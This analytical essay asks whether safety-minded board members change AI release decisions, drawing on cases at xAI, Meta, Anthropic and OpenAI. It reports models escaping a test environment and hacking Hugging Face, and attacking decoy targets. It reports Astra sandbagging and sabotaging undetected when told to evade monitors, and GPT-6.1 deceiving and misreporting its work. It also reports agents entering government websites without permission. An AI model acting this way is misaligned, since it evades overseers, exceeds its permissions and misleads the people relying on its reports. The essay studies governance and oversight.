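On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed new instructions that had told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people. The next day it launched a more capable model, Grok 4, without publishing safety test results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a summary of its tests in August.

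xAI had a safety specialist as an adviser and ran tests, but nobody outside the company knows whether a bad result would have delayed the model's release. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so he would count as safety-focused if the criterion were concern about catastrophe.

Meta planned to release Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release first to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Developers often postpone models for such reasons, so a late release is weak evidence of caution, even at a company with many safety experts, unless other evidence links the delay to a safety concern.

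### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could result in "a world that is less safe".

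No release changed that day, but the decision is relevant because Anthropic's policy required the board to approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. How each director voted and what the trustees advised are not public. Directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority. They became one on 14 April, according to an Anthropic announcement that Kingston quotes.

Dario Amodei, the director with the strongest record in safety research, was also the chief executive of the company that proposed the revision. He and his colleagues may have been right that pausing alone would do little good. People who take the danger seriously can reasonably disagree about whether a binding promise to stop reduces it, so a board full of safety researchers might have approved the same revision.

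### Claude Mythos Preview

At the start of April 2026, less than two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, received access through its Project Glasswing programme.

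Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations to join the preview. They included power, water and telecoms companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company said wider access would have to wait for "highly robust safeguards". In June it released what Axios called a safer version of the model.

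Anthropic's staff discovered the capabilities that caused the concern, and under the company's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. According to a secondhand account, the Financial Times reported that the trustees encouraged the limited release. If they did, this is the most direct evidence that a body designed to represent the public has influenced an AI developer's release.

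But the trustees' encouragement could have affected the decision only if the executives had not already chosen a limited release. The trustees must also have relied on persuasion, since the directors they had chosen were still a minority of the board when Anthropic announced the model. At least one trustee had relevant experience. According to Anthropic, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led a Californian working group on frontier AI models.

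The limited release also has a commercial explanation. Nolan (2026) cited early estimates that Anthropic might charge Glasswing participants about five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model, Opus, after covering the first $100 million of their costs. Large companies worried about hackers are also the customers Anthropic most wants. The limited release could therefore have been both safe and profitable, which makes it a poor test of whether a developer would choose safety when doing so costs it a lot of money.

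### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers did not know about this at the time, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI later built a simulation from the test's hardest tasks, with decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. When OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable public model that summer, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests.

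Part of the problem was incomplete monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model could use tools. A cautious director could not have intervened, because there was no warning yet.

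In response, OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

### GPT-6 Astra, slowed and then released

Astra was not involved in the break-in, but it was the next model OpenAI planned to release. The main events came within four weeks:

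- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules.
- **18 August:** It disclosed the pause in reinforcement learning and said that its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** It confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.
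- **3 September:** It released the model, first to a limited set of organisations.

Internal tests and expert assessments raised the concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, which suggests that the finding was communicated quickly.

The delay had at least two causes. Some of the slowdown began before the finding about Astra. Earlier that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. This slowdown was mainly a response to Hugging Face. The extra safeguards for Astra's release were based separately on the *Preparedness Framework*'s rules for the Critical level. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*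 notes that no OpenAI model had triggered those rules before.

OpenAI never published an original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The safeguards are easier to assess. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never pursued the decoys in the simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task.

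Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of these tests to stress that observing no failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. The revision makes the perfect score on the decoys less reassuring, though it doesn't cancel the improvement.

OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, as the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged. Developers often check a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that outside experts were alarmed by how OpenAI had built the model.

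In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would need to strengthen its ability to monitor such models. Concern about hacking held up the release until OpenAI had built safeguards, while monitoring became a research priority for afterwards. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking.

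### Who had the final word on Astra

OpenAI's statement of 1 September credits the *Preparedness Framework* and doesn't mention the SSC. Its August statements don't name a body that made the decision. But *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra.

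These accounts are compatible because the committee can have final authority under OpenAI's rules without having used it. Executives may have proposed a delay that its members were happy to accept. The committee might also have privately insisted on some of the safeguards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when the article appeared, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

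Paul Christiano, the SSC's newest member, joined on 9 September, six days after the release, so his membership can't explain the delay. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the model fell short on staying within scope, was more deceptive than the previous version, and did not always tell users what it had or hadn't done.

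The Associated Press (2026) attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. Neither fact shows who made the decision. Jain may have made it or advised an executive who did. The SSC may have been consulted or only told the result.

No public account connects Christiano with the decision, although he is an expert on this sort of fault and his arrival gave the committee a second safety researcher. He had been a member for only 19 days, and the researchers would have tested the model whoever sat on the committee.

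Another possible explanation is OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. After that model's failure, the company said that deception and unreliability could block a launch. GPT-6.1's reported faults are of that kind, so the 2025 procedure may have given the researchers an argument that the GPT-4o testers lacked. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not said which rule it applied.

The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. After that, another release with similar faults would have been hard to defend.

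GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks later. That month, OpenAI said it isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after release. These controls address the problems of the summer and autumn in general, but they don't show how far OpenAI corrected the specific faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from the public.

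### Comparing the cases

The table identifies safety-focused members by the research test where possible, but uses broader ties to AI safety for the ChatGPT release. "Incident" means a widely reported failure of the developer's own systems shortly before the decision.

| Case | Outcome | Safety-focused directors | Who raised a concern | Incident beforehand | Written threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
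| ChatGPT | Released | At least 2 on the board | Nobody known | No | No |
| GPT-4o update | Released, withdrawn from the third day | 1 of 4 on the SSC | Expert testers | No | None for flattery |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Second delay of about three weeks | 1 of 4 on the SSC | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Released | None known | Outside researchers, after the launch | Yes | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Postponed by months | None known | Engineers, about performance | No | Not relevant |
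| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to partners for about two months | At least 1 on the board | Staff, and reportedly trustees | No | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed and restricted, with new safeguards | 1 of 4 on the SSC | Staff and expert assessors | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | 2 of 5 on the SSC | Researchers | Yes | Internal standard |

Excluding Behemoth, where safety wasn't the issue, safety concerns changed four of seven releases before launch. All four were at companies with at least one safety researcher on the board. This is weak evidence that board composition affects release decisions, because only one of the seven cases, Grok 4, comes from a company without such a director. If composition made no difference and the four changed releases were distributed at random among the seven, Grok 4 would still be one of the unchanged releases 3/7 ≈ 43% of the time.

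OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have had the same four members when the company released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, when it delayed the open-weight model less than three months later, and when it slowed Astra in 2026. If so, something other than the committee's membership must explain why those decisions differed. Kolter's presence on the committee might still have been necessary for the delays, but it was not enough to stop the GPT-4o update.

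OpenAI's pause in August is also some evidence against the idea that a board needs many safety-focused directors. Toner, Ilya Sutskever and McCauley had all left the board after the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023. Without them, the company slowed down under Altman more openly than it had while they were directors. Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

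OpenAI acted on staff concerns about GPT-6.1 in 2026, but not on those about GPT-4o in 2025. The GPT-4o testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, and the quantitative results contradicted it. The researchers worried about GPT-6.1 had identified specific faults, and the head of safety systems publicly supported them. A senior manager's support probably matters more than the number of people who are worried, though two cases are too few to be sure.

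A public incident came before both Astra decisions and probably made the researchers' case easier to make. But xAI launched Grok 4 a day after its chatbot praised Hitler, so an incident is not enough to stop a release when the person in charge wants to continue. An incident isn't necessary for restraint either, since Anthropic restricted Mythos before the summer's break-ins became public.

Written thresholds have a good record in this small sample. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because a test result was near or above a threshold, and it checked its open-weight model against the High level before publishing the model. No comparable rule covered the concerns that were overruled, which were about flattery in GPT-4o and monitoring in Astra. Yet Anthropic limited Mythos soon after weakening its own rules, so executives can choose caution without a binding commitment.

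The type of danger may explain these decisions as much as any of these factors. The open-weight model could not be recalled, and Mythos and Astra could help people break into important systems. Flattery seemed minor and easy to reverse. The same directors and staff may have been more cautious when a mistake looked worse.

### Competition, regulators and publicity

Pressure from the US government could explain some of the restrictions even if directors had no influence. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported that officials wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. Astra then went through a voluntary federal review, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. If the review started around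 the time of that warning and took most of the allowed period, the company might have released the model in early September anyway.

But a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the model. So the government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay, although a company that expects scrutiny may act before anyone asks. The review also could not have caused the training pause on its own, since it concerned a model's release.

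Publicity explains the announcements better than the decisions behind them. The day before its developer conference and a meeting between technology executives and President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1. The news helped it look responsible, but the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, and critics have suspected this motive since OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019.

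Competition usually pushes companies to release sooner, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI announced its pause a few days later. If the fear of falling behind had been decisive, OpenAI could have used Anthropic's statement as an excuse to carry on. Competition may help explain why the delay was short, since Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

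Commercial interests can also favour caution. OpenAI was trying to sell its models for defence against hackers, and Fortune (2026) called these sales a critical source of revenue. A model that broke into a customer's systems would have damaged that business, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause. If he is right, the safety staff influenced the company partly because it could not easily replace them, which would give them some power even under a board with no safety experts.

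## Whether composition causes decisions or only reflects priorities

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra soon after Paul Christiano joined its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Even if he had argued for that decision, the people who invited him may already have been worried enough to withhold the model without him. The fifth premise is that such selection effects don't explain the changes in decisions.

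Christiano's appointment is a good case for testing this, because he, OpenAI and his critics all explained themselves in public.

### What Christiano joined, and why

Christiano has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, but has recused himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Few people can do this work, and joining OpenAI made him less available to do it for the government.

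Christiano wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising its safety practices. He is alarmed partly because he thinks AI may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Better models would then do more and better research, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He is also alarmed that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. The recent break-ins persuaded him that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

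He estimates the risk of losing control of AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. If control isn't lost in the first year, this implies a risk of (0.15 − 0.04)/0.96 ≈ 11.5% over the next two, or about 6% a year. Based on these rough figures, a seat on the committee would probably matter more later, when OpenAI may have different executives and will probably have public shareholders.

### Careful companies appoint careful people

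Careful companies tend to choose careful directors, so Christiano's appointment may only reflect OpenAI's existing priorities. The timing fits this explanation. Before he arrived, the company had paused some of its training and strengthened Astra's safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published an essay that called a race towards self-improving AI risky and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Christiano praised the essay, so on this question OpenAI was adding a director who agreed with one of its most senior executives.

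The best reply is that an appointment can outlast the priorities behind it. In an invented example, a careful chief executive would delay 80% of worrying models with or without a strong safety committee, while a bolder successor would delay 10% without the committee and 60% with it. A researcher who studied only the careful executive's years would conclude that the committee has no effect. But if there is an even chance that the successor takes over, the expected share of worrying models delayed later is 0.5 × (60 − 10) = 25 percentage points higher with the committee. The same reasoning applies if the careful executive stays but becomes bolder under more pressure from a rival or from investors.

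This reply works only if the bolder leader can't easily remove the members or ignore them. Altman's return within days of his dismissal in 2023 is a discouraging example. The SSC's powers are better protected now, because OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before making any important change to them. But that rule doesn't protect the members' seats, so a later board could keep the committee's veto and appoint members who would never use it.

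Delaware's approaching deadline for a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, rather than OpenAI's own caution, may explain why OpenAI filled a seat that autumn. The deadline can't explain why OpenAI chose somebody who expects AI to be dangerous, since someone without that view would also have met the requirement.

### Appointments made for show

Christiano's appointment could also have been symbolic, meant to reassure the public while nothing else changed. OpenAI had reason to want reassuring news because its models had broken into other companies' systems, as Raj noted in reporting the appointment, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The foundation's announcement praised Christiano as "an independent voice on whether the industry’s safeguards are adequate".

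If the aim was reassurance, though, he was an odd choice, because his first public act as a director was to criticise how the whole industry, including OpenAI, was handling the risk. Newspapers reported it as a warning from inside the company.

A member's good reputation can also give him some power, whatever the motive for appointing him. OpenAI has advertised Christiano's independence, so it would be embarrassing for the company if he resigned and said why. Executives might accept a safeguard or a short delay to keep him. But a director can resign only once, and the threat weakens each time he objects and stays. So an appointment made for show could still change a release or two, but probably not every release for years.

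### How a seat can change the person in it

Even a director with real power, whom the company chose for good reasons, may gradually stop using that power. Colleagues become friends, and a director who knows how hard they work may be more reluctant to tell them their model isn't ready. Confidentiality rules keep him from checking his judgement with outside experts, and if he holds shares, delaying the model costs him money.

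In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, who worked on East Asia under presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War came to have little effect on policy. George Ball, a senior diplomat, opposed escalation. His colleagues encouraged him to argue against the war at meetings, felt that they had heard the other side, and carried on. Other officials kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over a more important one later, which Thomson called the "effectiveness trap".

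A safety researcher on the SSC could make the same mistake. It may be sensible to accept one doubtful release to save influence for opposing a more dangerous model, but a director who reasons this way every time will never object to any release.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought Christiano's appointment would have effects of this kind. Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity. He thought AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community, and that the first step towards undoing this was to speak honestly about those companies, which Christiano had in effect agreed not to do. Ngo also gave up his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre influenced by Christiano's ideas.

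Some evidence supports Ngo's view about public speech. In the online discussion of the appointment, readers thought Christiano had softened his tone because he was now a director. But one of them also found the statement starker than his earlier public writing. Both could be true if his worries had grown faster than his caution about voicing them.

The argument about Christiano's silence went back to 2021, when he left OpenAI. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), departing employees risked losing their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. It listed Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among those whose role made this worrying, since it is hard to trust an evaluator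 who isn't allowed to criticise the company being evaluated.

OpenAI promised in 2024 to release former staff from these terms, although *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether everyone had received the offer. In September 2026, Christiano confirmed to a reader that he had signed the standard agreement and said he hadn't discussed it publicly before. The reader thought this counted against his willingness to blow the whistle, but found his long explanation fairly reasonable. Christiano also said that he owns no OpenAI equity and had none when he joined the government, so money is less likely to sway him than a director with a large shareholding.

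Christiano's defenders made a broader case for working inside powerful institutions. One suggested a division of labour, in which some thoughtful people give up part of their public voice to reason with those in charge, while others stay independent and speak freely. This seems reasonable as long as the outsiders can learn enough to criticise the company well, but it works badly if the best-informed people all join it and can't tell anyone what they see. Another reader trusted Christiano to resign and explain himself if the job turned out badly.

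Insiders on a board can still judge independently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, voted as a member of its earlier board to dismiss the chief executive, though he soon changed sides.

### Conduct that would count as evidence

The table applies Christiano's own standard, behaviour that outsiders can verify, to his appointment.

| Subject | Evidence that the seat matters | Evidence that it doesn't |
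|---|---|---|
| Releases | OpenAI delays a model that its written thresholds would allow, and says the SSC required this | Executives' plans go ahead unchanged, even when staff object |
| Monitoring | The next flagship model is easier to monitor than Astra, or the SSC explains why it accepted one that isn't | Monitoring gets harder again and nobody explains why |
| Resources | The SSC hires its own technical staff | The SSC still depends on briefings from executives |
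| Public speech | Christiano criticises a particular OpenAI decision, or resigns and gives reasons | He criticises the industry in general but never a decision by OpenAI |

Silence from the SSC would fit either column.

An early test came within weeks, around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had all pressed it to keep its models' reasoning readable. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote directly to the SSC and two advisory groups, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee will hear less about future dangers, however expert its members are.

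OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three said that OpenAI had given them different reasons. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI told Korbak it was about how he communicated with METR, the group investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and told Wang it was about access to an executive's email. The three also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and executives, Engadget reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the SSC could find out.

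OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models monitorable and setting clear rules for working with outside safety groups. TheZvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would say this whether or not it meant it. It would be more convincing if OpenAI published the rules and then tolerated employees who used them to criticise the company. It is unclear whether the committee or Christiano replied to the letter.

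### Exit and voice

Someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave it, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and argued that exit can weaken voice. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, whose service stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers didn't force it to improve.

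Hirschman thought that loyalty helps by keeping unhappy members around long enough to complain, and that their complaints carry more weight if they could credibly leave. He also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. A researcher who quits an AI developer because its models might kill people is in as much danger from them as before, which is a reason to stay and argue, but also to keep campaigning after leaving.

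Jacob Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he first took his worries to his managers and considered a safety role, but felt that even that role would make him "complicit in the race". He resigned in early September, a day or two before Christiano's appointment.

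His resignation was a credible signal because it was expensive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared that a race would lead it to cut corners later. His case therefore does not show a company ignoring a warning about a particular model.

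Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the letter with bringing three senators with very different views of AI behind one bill. Hindustan Times's *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that the leaders of rival developers agreed within days that it was time to slow down, and that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Critics thought the fears were overblown and saw the resignation as part of a coordinated push for rules that would favour the biggest companies.

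In October, Coxon told New York's city council that frontier AI development needed to slow down. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The bill would make leaving a developer less costly financially, though Coxon would have received nothing because he revealed no secrets or violations.

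Coxon's departure barely changed the balance of opinion inside the companies. TheZvi quoted Wang's guess that the 1,386 people who signed a petition that summer to pace AI development were 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, so losing one worried researcher lowers the worried share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An employee in Coxon's position could therefore draw attention by leaving, with almost no effect on the share of worried staff.

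A director who resigned in protest would do much more harm to the cause. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, if Christiano left the SSC, the chance of a majority vote to halt a release would fall from 57% back to 20%. He might attract as much attention as Coxon did, but a weaker committee would review the next model.

If the researchers most worried about safety keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, and nobody may be left to notice the next problem. A joint threat to leave avoids this if it works, because nobody has to go. OpenAI's employees used such a threat to bring back Altman in 2023, but no comparable group has used one to stop a release.

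Two of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic voiced their concerns publicly and, as far as is known, kept their jobs and their influence inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems. Speaking out while staying is probably the most useful form of dissent where an employer tolerates it. The dismissals at OpenAI a month later, whatever their real cause, may have made employees elsewhere less sure that their own employers would tolerate it.

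### When the whole board agrees

Even if safety-focused members keep their judgement, a company could still have too many who think alike. Suppose each of seven directors judges a release correctly 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. If they all trained in the same field, trust the same tests and therefore make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single director.

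Discussion can make like-minded groups more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, discuss climate change and other disputed subjects (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). The liberals became more liberal, the conservatives became more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less. A board of people who fear AI might likewise become more fearful through discussion.

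Such a board might also undervalue the benefits of release. Journalists can find someone hurt by a model and ask who approved it, but nobody knows which patients or small businesses a delayed model would have helped. A director whose job is to prevent harm therefore has more to fear from approving a harmful model than from delaying a useful one. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious commercial reason to favor release, but they could still be right when they argue that more capable models usually follow instructions better and may help researchers make later ones safe. If so, a delay could also reduce safety.

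A shared outlook doesn't always lead to caution. Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Yet Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger well and still "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. If he is right, safety-minded people at a company could all believe that it must stay ahead, and adding another of them would do little to challenge that belief. A sceptical outsider who asked for evidence that a rival was about to overtake the company might do more.

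### How to detect an effect

The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare a company's releases before and after an appointment, but other things tend to change at the same time. OpenAI announced in 2024 that Zico Kolter had joined its Safety and Security Committee. Within weeks of his joining, Altman left the committee and the committee gained a say over launches. If OpenAI's releases became more careful after that, Kolter, Altman's absence or the new powers could each be the reason. Christiano's appointment is no easier to study, because it came in the same week as Coxon's resignation.

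A single developer also makes few major releases, so a difference between releases before and after an appointment could be due to chance. Suppose OpenAI changed none of its five releases before an appointment and three of the five after it. If three changes fell at random among the ten releases, all three would come after the appointment one time in 12. Waiting for more releases would make chance easier to rule out, but it would also leave more time for other things to change.

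Published votes and dissents would show who objected to a release and whether anyone's vote was pivotal. Researchers can study appeals courts partly because judges sign their opinions. The SSC's discussions are confidential, and publishing them might change what members say. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that US Federal Reserve policymakers voiced less disagreement after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. To avoid this, each member could record a private verdict before any discussion, and the company could publish the verdicts a year or two later. Comparing them with the final decision would show who had persuaded whom. But with only two or three such committees in the industry, researchers would mostly learn about a dozen or so individuals, and couldn't say whether another safety expert would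 have the same effect.

Departures unrelated to a company's priorities offer a cleaner test of whether composition affects decisions, since the company didn't choose the change. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, in *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), studied more than 200 sudden deaths of directors and found that share prices fell by just under 1% on average. AI developers' boards have only a few dozen members in total, so decades could pass without enough deaths for a similar study.

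The nearest example at an AI developer is Will Hurd, who left OpenAI's board in 2023 for a reason unrelated to safety, to run for US president. The board shrank that year, which allowed four directors to dismiss Altman. But four votes would still have been a majority of seven if Hurd alone had stayed. The result also depended on other departures, including that of Reid Hoffman, who left because of his investments in AI, so Hurd's departure wasn't a clean experiment.

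Researchers could also compare a developer that appoints a safety expert with others that don't, so that events affecting the whole industry cancel out. This works only if rivals don't react to the appointment or its effects, but AI developers watch each other closely. If OpenAI delayed a model because of a new director, Anthropic might delay one too, which would hide the director's effect, or release one sooner to win OpenAI's customers, which would exaggerate it.

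There are also too few rival developers to compare against. If one of five developers makes an appointment, the strongest result the comparison could give is that its releases change more than those of the other four. That would happen one time in five even if the appointment had no effect and each developer was equally likely to change the most.
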